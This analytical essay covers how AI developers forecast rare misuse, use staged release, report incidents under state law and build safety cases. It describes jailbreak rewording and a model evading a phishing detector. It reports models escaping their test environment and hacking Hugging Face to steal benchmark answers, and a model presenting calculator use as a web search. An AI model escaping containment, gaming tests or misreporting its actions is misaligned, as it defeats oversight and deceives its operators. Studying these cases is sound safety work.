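aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose each request has a one in 10,000 chance of working, independently of the others. In a test of 100 requests, all of them would fail 99% of the time. Across 10,000 requests, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

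Some requests are much more dangerous than others, however, and a small test probably doesn't include the worst ones. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
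4. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Along this line, the exponent in the probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the tester measures the first two rows, finds that the exponent shrinks by a third, and uses that rate to calculate the other rows.

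| Number of requests | Exponent of 10 | Chance that the most dangerous request works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who saw 1,000 refusals in a row would thus have reason to expect trouble at 100,000 requests.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give developers false confidence. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a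 bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, or 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These factors make the errors sound worse than they were, because most of the probabilities were tiny. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points.

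In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the most dangerous request would work more than half the time. No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many requests as its test set, while popular services handle billions.

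### Later tests of the forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real ChatGPT messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues had used a single model and a fixed set of instructions to write their requests, which probably made them more uniform than what real people type.

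Part of the explanation may be that a small test lacks a rare kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately hard, but 0.32% were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A randomly drawn test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while 891 prompts in use have a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no attacks, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them can't show how well the attacks work.

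They addressed this by training the model until its worst failures lay closer to the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on the kinds of request used in training.

Angell and colleagues improved the inputs to the forecast. They altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, collected its answers, and corrected for the alteration by giving each answer the weight

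weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to estimate single rare events, and suggests using its results as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

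Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy test. The second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and if the random split separated individual rewordings, nearly every original request had versions in both groups.

Testers still have to choose which requests to sample, however good their calculations are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates in stages how often twelve models produce extremely long answers. If one prompt in 10 leads to a long answer, one in 10 of those to a longer one, and one in 10 of those to an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of one in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200 trials, but the results varied substantially with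 the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often such answers occur in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI can take realistic test requests from ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations without the users' identities and replaced the old model's last answer with one from an unreleased model. They counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, to forecast the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of these forecasts as a factor of 1.5.

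That is much better than a factor of 50, but the forecasts concern more common behaviour, and some of them were far off. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its web browser as a calculator, and present this as a search, in 1.7 answers per 100,000. The true figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the method did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but where rates changed by half or more, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases.

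Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real answers, and calculated how common one would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. A kind that makes up 0.00286% of answers would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there are at most ten new kinds that common, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. They found none for GPT-5.4. However, a kind that makes up slightly less than 0.00286% of answers would still occur nearly 290 times a day if the model gave 10 million answers a day.

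OpenAI acknowledges that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Adversaries who learn

All of these estimates depend on the future resembling the sample. That assumption is less reliable for misuse than for floods, because criminals respond to defences and choose their requests according to what has worked. Flood engineers can often rely on it because rain does not depend on where they built the walls.

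Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of harmfully answering a StrongREJECT request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Another model then wrote 25 ordinary rewordings, and the most effective one had a 19% chance of getting a harmful answer. A tester who samples wordings at random mostly measures typical ones, while a user who tries all 25 can find the most effective one and keep using it.

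Successful methods also spread. Suppose one request in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, so 10 million requests a day produce 100 failures. One of those users posts the wording on a forum, and 50,000 people each use it once a day. There are now about 50,000 failures a day, although the model hasn't changed and the original test was correct. The aggregate risk formula still holds, but the tester's values of p no longer describe the requests people are sending.

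A tester can allow for limited change in the mix of requests. If no kind of request becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the sample, the limit from 1,000 clean trials rises from 0.3% to 3%. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a similar adjustment for the forecast, in which the tester runs it for ten times as many requests. Neither adjustment covers a trick that criminals invent after the test, because its share of the sample was zero and multiplying that by ten still gives zero.

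Checking that new requests resemble the old ones overall doesn't solve this either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases. Two requests of a new and dangerous kind among 10 million hardly affect any average, but they can determine the worst result.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study adversaries who adapt or changes in the kinds of request. They hope that past requests will represent future ones for many risks, and they suggest updating the forecast during use. That hope seems reasonable for most misuse, since most reported cases have been crude and relied on ordinary abilities. It is least reasonable for skilled and patient attackers, who may well cause the worst case.

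Red teaming, in which testers search for failures, imitates such attackers more closely. But Jones and colleagues point out that testers can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but finding none doesn't put an upper limit on how often attackers will succeed.

The sample may also leave out the people who matter most. Williams and colleagues used only conversations whose users allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and a careful fraudster can turn that setting off. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests made through other companies' software.

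### A rare output and a new use

Even with a perfect sample, the forecast by Jones and colleagues covers only behaviour that someone has defined in advance. They had to choose a sentence or keyword before they could estimate how often a model would produce it. The method suits rare outputs, which a model nearly always refuses to write but occasionally writes anyway.

A new use may not involve any rare output. A model will almost always write a polite payment reminder when asked, whether the request comes from a plumber or an impostor. The elicitation probability is therefore close to 1, and no tester would count the answer as a failure.

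Suppose a developer had tested a model on 10 million friendly conversations and found no failures, before anyone had thought of running romance scams with chatbots. By the rule of three, the kinds of failure the developer was looking for would occur in fewer than one conversation in 3 million. That limit would have been correct, but it would not have applied to romance scams, because nobody had classed a friendly message as a failure.

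Some new uses depend on rare outputs. For example, a criminal with an original plan may need instructions that the model normally refuses to give, and the forecast can help estimate how hard they will be to get. If every step needs just ordinary writing, the Good–Turing estimate is the only one of these methods that applies, because it counts incidents rather than outputs. But it relies on incidents that people have already noticed and reported.

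## What gradual release reveals and what it misses

A developer can find misuses that nobody listed by releasing a model and watching what people do with it. In gradual release, the developer makes the model available in steps and corrects problems as they appear. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and has practised some form of it since 2019. Its record shows that release reveals common misuse well, including kinds whose frequency the company had misjudged. Release reveals much less about skilled, patient or one-off misuse, which probably includes the worst case.

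### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced four sizes of GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It published the second size in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company learned during those nine months.

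OpenAI sorted potential abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could program a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. Its staff found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing on the forums they monitored, but they saw nobody writing the code to do it. The people discussing it understood little about machine learning.

This was reassuring only about the two lower tiers. Solaiman and colleagues thought the top tier was the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and acknowledged that they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI also could not see how people used the published versions, which ran on other people's computers, so it had to rely largely on what users wrote in public.

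Solaiman and colleagues also predicted that someone would have a reason to build an easy interface for generating text in bulk, because GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages. They thought such an interface could let unskilled people misuse a model, but they could not tell when it would appear.

### What people did with GPT-3

In June 2020, seven months after the last GPT-2 release, OpenAI opened its own interface to GPT-3. Selected programmers could send requests to the model, which stayed on the company's computers. This made the model easier to use, but it also let OpenAI see the requests, limit their number and cut off a customer.

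OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for misleading political content, and later for malware written with Codex, its programming model. But it stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, neither of which had featured as prominently in its risk assessments.

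The GPT-3 paper had already listed spam as a misuse, so in that case release did more to correct the priorities among misuses than to correct the list. Release also provided some of the information that taxonomies lack about how often misuses occur. But OpenAI published no breakdown of the hundreds of actors and no total number of users, so outsiders could not work out how common any kind of misuse was.

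OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. The company came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. It may have overcorrected, since the Iranian operation exposed in October 2026 had much more success with its articles than with its comments.

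OpenAI found that existing academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing, partly because the requests in those tests were written in a different style from real ones. It built new tests and filters in response. It also admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy, which means people can be harmed while the company is still writing one.

### A dispute about the history of caution

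OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning behind the company's approach. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do all the mental work people do, to arrive in a sudden leap. If so, developers could only practise for it by treating weaker systems, such as GPT-2, with "outsized caution". The company now expects steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so it sees releasing models as helping safety.

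Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped write both the 2019 report and the 2022 lessons, objected to this account of GPT-2. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of it depended on expecting a leap. He thought that under the post's burden of proof, a company should "just keep shipping" unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

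Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 report supports him. Solaiman and colleagues said they delayed release because of the risk of misuse and because they needed time to study it. They used findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones, which was in effect iterative deployment. The absence of known misuse doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger doesn't materialise.

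The burden of proof matters more than the history. A developer that needs strong evidence of harm before it slows down won't respond to misuse it can't see. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a problem grows exponentially, anyone who waits for visible effects responds too late. Suppose cases of some fraud double every three months. A company that starts building a defence when it sees 100 cases a month, and needs six months to finish, will face 400 a month by then.

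Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always differ so little. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, experience with the predecessor may not help much. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

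### Why the worst cases may stay hidden

**Successful misuse is the least likely to be noticed.** Suppose 100 criminal operations use a chatbot, 90 of them clumsy and 10 skilled. The company that runs it catches half of the clumsy ones and one in ten of the skilled ones, 46 in all. Skilled operations make up 10% of the total but only about 2% of those caught. If a skilled operation does 50 times as much harm as a clumsy one, the nine that escape account for about three-quarters of all the harm. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real bias. Most of the people the FBI warned in 2025 about a cryptocurrency scam did not know they were victims.

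**A provider sees only its own service.** AkiraBot, a program that advertises dubious search-engine services, shows how little that can be. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, a report by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes how it works:

1. The bot copies text from a small business's website.
2. It sends the text to an OpenAI model, with instructions to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages.
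3. The model writes a message tailored to that business.
4. The bot submits the message through the site's contact form or chat window. It gets past the puzzles meant to stop bots, and routes its traffic through other computers to disguise the source.

OpenAI received requests for marketing copy. Each business got one message, worded differently from the others, so a filter looking for repeated text would have missed it. SentinelLABS could see the whole operation because it had found the bot's files, including its logs.

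With an open-weight model, the developer doesn't even see the requests, so outsiders can discover misuse only from its effects or the user's mistakes.

Misuse can go undetected for four months even when it is crude, high-volume spam, which should be among the easier kinds to spot. The oldest AkiraBot files that SentinelLABS found date from September 2024. By January 2025 the bot had recorded successful messages to more than 80,000 websites, or roughly 670 a day. OpenAI disabled the account key involved after SentinelLABS shared its research. This one case can't show how long detection usually takes.

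The cost of such a delay is roughly

harm before correction = harm per day × days until correction

If each of AkiraBot's first 80,000 messages wasted one minute of somebody's time, together they wasted about 1,300 hours, which is a nuisance. A scam that took $2,000 from each of ten people a day would cost its victims $2.4 million over the same 120 days.

**Skilled actors take time to adopt a tool.** Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that it takes time to build a model into a working malicious system. This may partly explain why the influence operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 spread less than the ones it exposed in October 2026, though better models and closer scrutiny probably contributed too. Little misuse in the first year after a release may only mean that capable groups are still learning to use the model.

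A released model can also become more dangerous without being retrained. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. The higher limit makes it practical to run programs that let the model work by itself. Somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government, and the company learns of it from journalists. The scenario shows how a test before release could be accurate about the model and still miss what people later build around it.

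**Some harm is irreversible or comes all at once.** Developers can learn from mistakes only if the first one is survivable. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, blocking the next request within an hour wouldn't stop the virus from spreading. In the formula above, a short delay doesn't help if the first day's harm is already intolerable. Smaller harms, such as lost savings or a swung election, can also be irreversible.

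Nobody can recall released weights, so a problem discovered after release may never be corrected. OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually and could pause between steps, but it couldn't take back copies of a version it had already published. Holding back the next version also gave only limited protection, because students had already replicated GPT-2 and one group published a similar model.

### Correcting a model after release

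O'Brien and colleagues accept that testing before release will miss some dangers, and propose that developers prepare for this as security teams prepare for break-ins. A developer would decide in advance what should trigger action and who has the authority to take it. It would then monitor use, apply a correction when something goes wrong, and review the incident afterwards. The five kinds of correction they describe are restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its abilities, banning particular uses, and shutting it down.

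Few of these measures would have worked well against AkiraBot. OpenAI restricted the user, but the operator could try to open another account. The bot's volume of about 670 messages a day is plausible for an honest business, so a limit low enough to stop it would also have stopped honest customers. A filter on the model's output would have found ordinary marketing copy. OpenAI's rules already banned using its models for spam. Shutting down the model would have worked only until the operator switched to another one, and every legitimate user would have lost access to it.

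Corrections are more useful when the misuse depends on something distinctive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering outputs to stop the spread of dangerous biological designs, where a filter has something to recognise. They warn that a company may hesitate to act because customers depend on the model and competitors may not show the same restraint. They suggest exempting approved safety-critical users, such as emergency services, from some restrictions to reduce the effect on customers. They exclude open-weight models from the framework because most of the restrictions couldn't be enforced on them.

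### What developers must report

Each company sees only its own service. Incident-reporting laws could help, because a government office that receives reports from all the companies can compare them. California passed such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind it: regulators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence that later rules can be based on.

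Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a collection of AI legislation, developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. One kind of critical incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

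- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committed a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", the legal term for tricking people into handing over property, so fraud can count, though hardly any real cases would.

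| Hypothetical case | Reportable as catastrophic harm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a chatbot to write its messages and steals $2 billion | No | People direct the fraud |
| A chatbot runs a scam by itself and steals $6 million | No | The loss is too small |
| A chatbot runs a scam by itself and steals $1.5 billion in a single incident | Yes | It meets both conditions |
| Chatbots secretly persuade enough voters to swing an election | No | The list doesn't include persuasion |
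| A bot sends spam to 80,000 businesses | No | The loss is too small, and spam isn't on the list |

The other kinds of critical incident don't close these gaps. One covers death or bodily injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and another covers death or bodily injury after the developer loses control of a model. The third covers deception, but only when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

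The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions as California's law, so it covers fraud and persuasion no better. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, starting when they determine that one has happened or have good reason to believe so. Neither law provides a way to detect incidents that go unnoticed, so the shorter deadline helps only with those that somebody has noticed.

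The public will learn less, and later, because California and New York keep individual reports out of their public records. California must produce anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, and New York from January 2028.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. This was a malfunction rather than misuse. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under state law, though one might expect the law to cover an incident this serious. LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed that the incident did not fit three of the four kinds the law covers and found it unclear whether it fit the fourth. It called the bar exceptionally high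 for a basic, low-cost reporting duty.

The public heard about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. The company has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill instead of vetoing it, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In November the state published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

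Lowering the threshold until every fraud counted would swamp the office, since the FBI alone received about 61 AI-related complaints a day in 2025. For common misuse, periodic totals would be more useful, such as how many accounts a company banned for fraud and how long each had been active before the ban. Regulators could then see whether detection was getting faster. OpenAI said in 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents.

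### When trial and error works

Defenders of release reasonably answer these objections by pointing out that a model nobody uses yields no information about misuse either. No laboratory exercise had shown OpenAI that medical spam would be so common. A company that withholds a model may also learn nothing while a competitor releases a similar one. The Hugging Face hack shows that even an unreleased model can do harm.

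Withholding a model from the public doesn't mean withholding it from everybody, so the reply is too strong. During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to versions it had not yet published. Researchers at Cornell studied how readers responded to generated disinformation and found that larger models brought diminishing gains in passing for human writers. A group at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model. In May, OpenAI also published samples of text from all four sizes so that people could build detectors before the largest versions came out. This work showed something about what criminals could do with the model, but not what they would choose to do.

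Whether the extra information from a public release is worth its cost depends on the misuse.

| Misuse | How release reveals it | What the developer can do then |
|---|---|---|
| Racist role-play on a hosted chatbot | Directly, in the requests | Change the model or ban the user |
| Bulk spam through a hosted model | Sometimes only through outsiders | Ban accounts; each message did little harm |
| Fraud through a hosted model | Partly, since many victims never report it | Protect later victims, but not the first ones |
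| Covert political persuasion | Mostly when the operators are careless | Expose it, perhaps after the vote |
| Fraud with an open-weight model | Only through its effects | Very little |
| Help with a weapon of mass destruction | Possibly only after an attack | Prevent a repetition |

Trial and error works well for the first two rows, where mistakes do little harm and the developer can correct them. It is a poor method for the last row, because the developer learns of the problem only after the harm is done. OpenAI concedes that some future models may be too risky to release widely, and suggests limiting them to trusted users or controlled settings.

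Gradual release can reveal a new kind of fraud while it is still small, and a company that acts quickly may spare thousands of people. But the first victims lose money before the company learns of the scam, and they never agreed to take part in a test. Their losses are a reason to require faster detection and some form of compensation, even where a public release is the right decision.

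## Limiting harm without a complete list of misuses

A bank that freezes a suspicious transfer protects the victim whether the criminal used a fake romance, a fake invoice or a new trick. Most harmful uses of a language model depend on a few similar bottlenecks. A criminal needs accounts, a way to reach people and get their attention, and usually a way to collect money. Guarding those points could limit the harm even if nobody can list all the uses. This argument is good for theft but much weaker for harm done to one person in private. Many defences also stop only a share of attempts, so the harm can still grow as attempts increase.

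### Distribution as the bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of the argument in a March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Meta's language model LLaMA had just leaked, and many experts expected a wave of scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they knew of no documented malicious use outside research, although slightly weaker models had been public for years. They did not think the cost of producing lies was holding influence operations back. Similarly, spammers have to find the few people who will fall for a scam, and may write unconvincingly on purpose so that only those people reply.

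Narayanan and Kapoor also proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious misuse after a few more months. Such reports are now common. Many of the influence operations that OpenAI exposed struggled to find an audience, which is consistent with their argument. The scam networks it banned fit an exception in the original essay, where they called personalised conversation probably the biggest threat from language models, for both disinformation and fraud.

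That June, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* gave the example of a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly affected the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and a hoaxer could have made it without AI. It spread because the account that posted it had a verification badge and looked like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted it.

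After the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Imitating any of the others without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They argued that people seek out false claims that suit their existing views, so additional fakes mostly compete for the same readers.

The cost estimate is for a single fake. At $300 each, a thousand different fakes would cost $300,000 without AI and very little with it. That saving matters only if the additional fakes reach an audience, which Kapoor and Narayanan doubt. They acknowledge that the collection may be missing many cases, and they set aside its four financial scams as a different problem.

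*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes that quality, cost and distribution are the main limits. It found that, to reduce their legal and reputational risks, influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone. It also found that social context affects whether content reaches people and resonates with them. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore limit misuse too, though it presumably restrains a well-known consultant more than an anonymous foreign operator.

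### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison with older tools into a method. They designed it for open-weight models:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
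4. Look for evidence that the models add risk despite those defences, compared with older tools or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They scored seven published studies, each on a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary analysis, the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people. The finding on software flaws dates from early 2024. By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

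The method starts by naming a threat, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out "unknown unknowns".

### Where the data on spear phishing run out

One of the seven studies covered spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person. Julian Hazell had models write personalised emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament but did not send them. Kapoor and colleagues found that he identified the threat clearly. However, he did not examine whether such emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

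Later studies provide more evidence. Suppose the threat is a fraudster with little skill who emails a company's staff to steal their passwords.

The FBI's phishing figures don't separate personalised emails, known as spear phishing, from mass mailings, but the difference matters. Czybik and colleagues cite a report in which the security company Barracuda linked spear phishing to 66% of data breaches, although such emails made up only 0.1% of phishing emails.

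Email services check a message's sender and links as well as its wording. Browsers warn about fraudulent websites, and operating systems restrict downloaded files. Because of these defences, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common assumption that an attack has succeeded once someone clicks.

**Evidence of marginal risk.** The yearly loss is roughly

loss = emails sent × share delivered × share clicked × share of clicks that cause a loss × average loss

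Researchers have concentrated on the click rate, which AI personalisation raised in the German university experiment. To test how much personal detail helps, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails based on four levels of information, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level raised the emails' convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a worker would choose to click by 28%, so the odds roughly double from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Wrong or out-of-place details made people suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were simulated, so they may act differently with a real inbox.

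None of these studies measured how many clicks lead to a loss. For ethical reasons, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did not test its emails on their targets, and instead asked other people how suspicious the emails looked.

The click studies are compatible with three different outcomes. If personalisation doubles the clicks and nothing else changes, losses double. If browser warnings and login checks stop nearly all the additional attacks, losses hardly change. If clicks double and criminals also send ten times as many emails because writing them is easier, losses could rise twentyfold.

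*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Heiding and colleagues, also tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well above 90% at detecting the intention of emails, with few false alarms. But criminals can use a detector too. Czybik and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model rewrote phishing emails until another no longer flagged them.

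The largest unknowns about spear phishing are how many emails criminals send and what happens after a click. Without this information, nobody can state the marginal risk in dollars, even though spear phishing is among the most studied misuses of language models.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that runs on its developer's computers. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

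- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- If the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will remain in place and effective for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer estimates the harm from novices with this formula:

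expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

A novice's chance of success depends on how much time they spend. Experts estimate that chance for novices with no assistant and for novices with an unprotected one. Paid testers then try to get around the safeguards, and the developer records how long they take. Suppose a project takes four weeks with an unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards takes another six. A novice would then need ten weeks to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up sooner.

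With invented figures of 100 attempts a year and $50 million of damage per success, the calculation looks like this:

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | $50 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | $250 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.4% | $70 million |

The protected assistant adds $20 million a year, so it would pass if the threshold were $25 million.

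Safeguards can also fail after release, so the testers keep working and the developer promises to correct problems within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a method that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which left enough time to respond. But if a crime takes only an afternoon, someone could commit it long before a correction that takes a month.

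Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It still improves on a bare test score, because a critic can see which number to dispute. But every input is specific to one crime. A developer can't estimate how many people will attempt a crime it hasn't identified, or write test requests that represent what those people would ask.

### Extending a safety case to unlisted uses

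When a model's possible uses can't all be listed, it is hard to support the claim that only one pathway matters. In the example, that claim depends on experts' assessment of what the model can do. Experts might defend it for a weapon that few people know how to make, but hardly for fraud.

If a developer wrote a separate case for each pathway, the permitted risks would add up. Twenty pathways that each stay below $25 million could together add almost $500 million, and unlisted pathways would add an unknown amount.

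Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a model's safeguards on a representative task that is especially easy or close to legitimate use. If users can't get the model's help with that task, they probably can't get help with the rest of the category. This could work for malware. For fraud, though, the task closest to legitimate use is something like a polite payment reminder, which the model should write for anyone. Users don't have to evade the safeguards to get one, so the test doesn't show whether the safeguards would prevent the other tasks.

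In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a safety case based on the model lacking the ability to cause the harm. Such a case can cover unlisted uses, because a model that can't write a coherent page can't help with any crime that needs one. Current models write well, so this case no longer works for text. For models with a dangerous ability, Shah and colleagues rely on red teaming, and they say that more research is needed to relate its results to overall risk.

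A safety case about payments looks more promising than one about the model. To show that a daily withdrawal limit works, a bank needs a list of the ways money can leave an account, and it already has one. But the limit has to be firm, because if customers can lift it by phone, someone deceived by a romance scam will do so.

### Measures that need no list

Other measures also work without anyone foreseeing the misuse, but the evidence for them is uneven.

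| Measure | What it restricts | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for heavy users | Accounts per criminal | No measured effect on misuse in the proposals discussed here |
| Volume limits | Messages per account | No measured effect in those proposals; OpenAI's caps on length made little difference |
| Liability | Losses that companies can leave to victims | A plausible incentive, but no measured effect in those proposals |
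| Spam filters | Messages delivered | An estimated 300-fold reduction in spam |
| Freezing transfers | Money that criminals keep | The FBI's team froze 58% of the money it pursued in 2025 |

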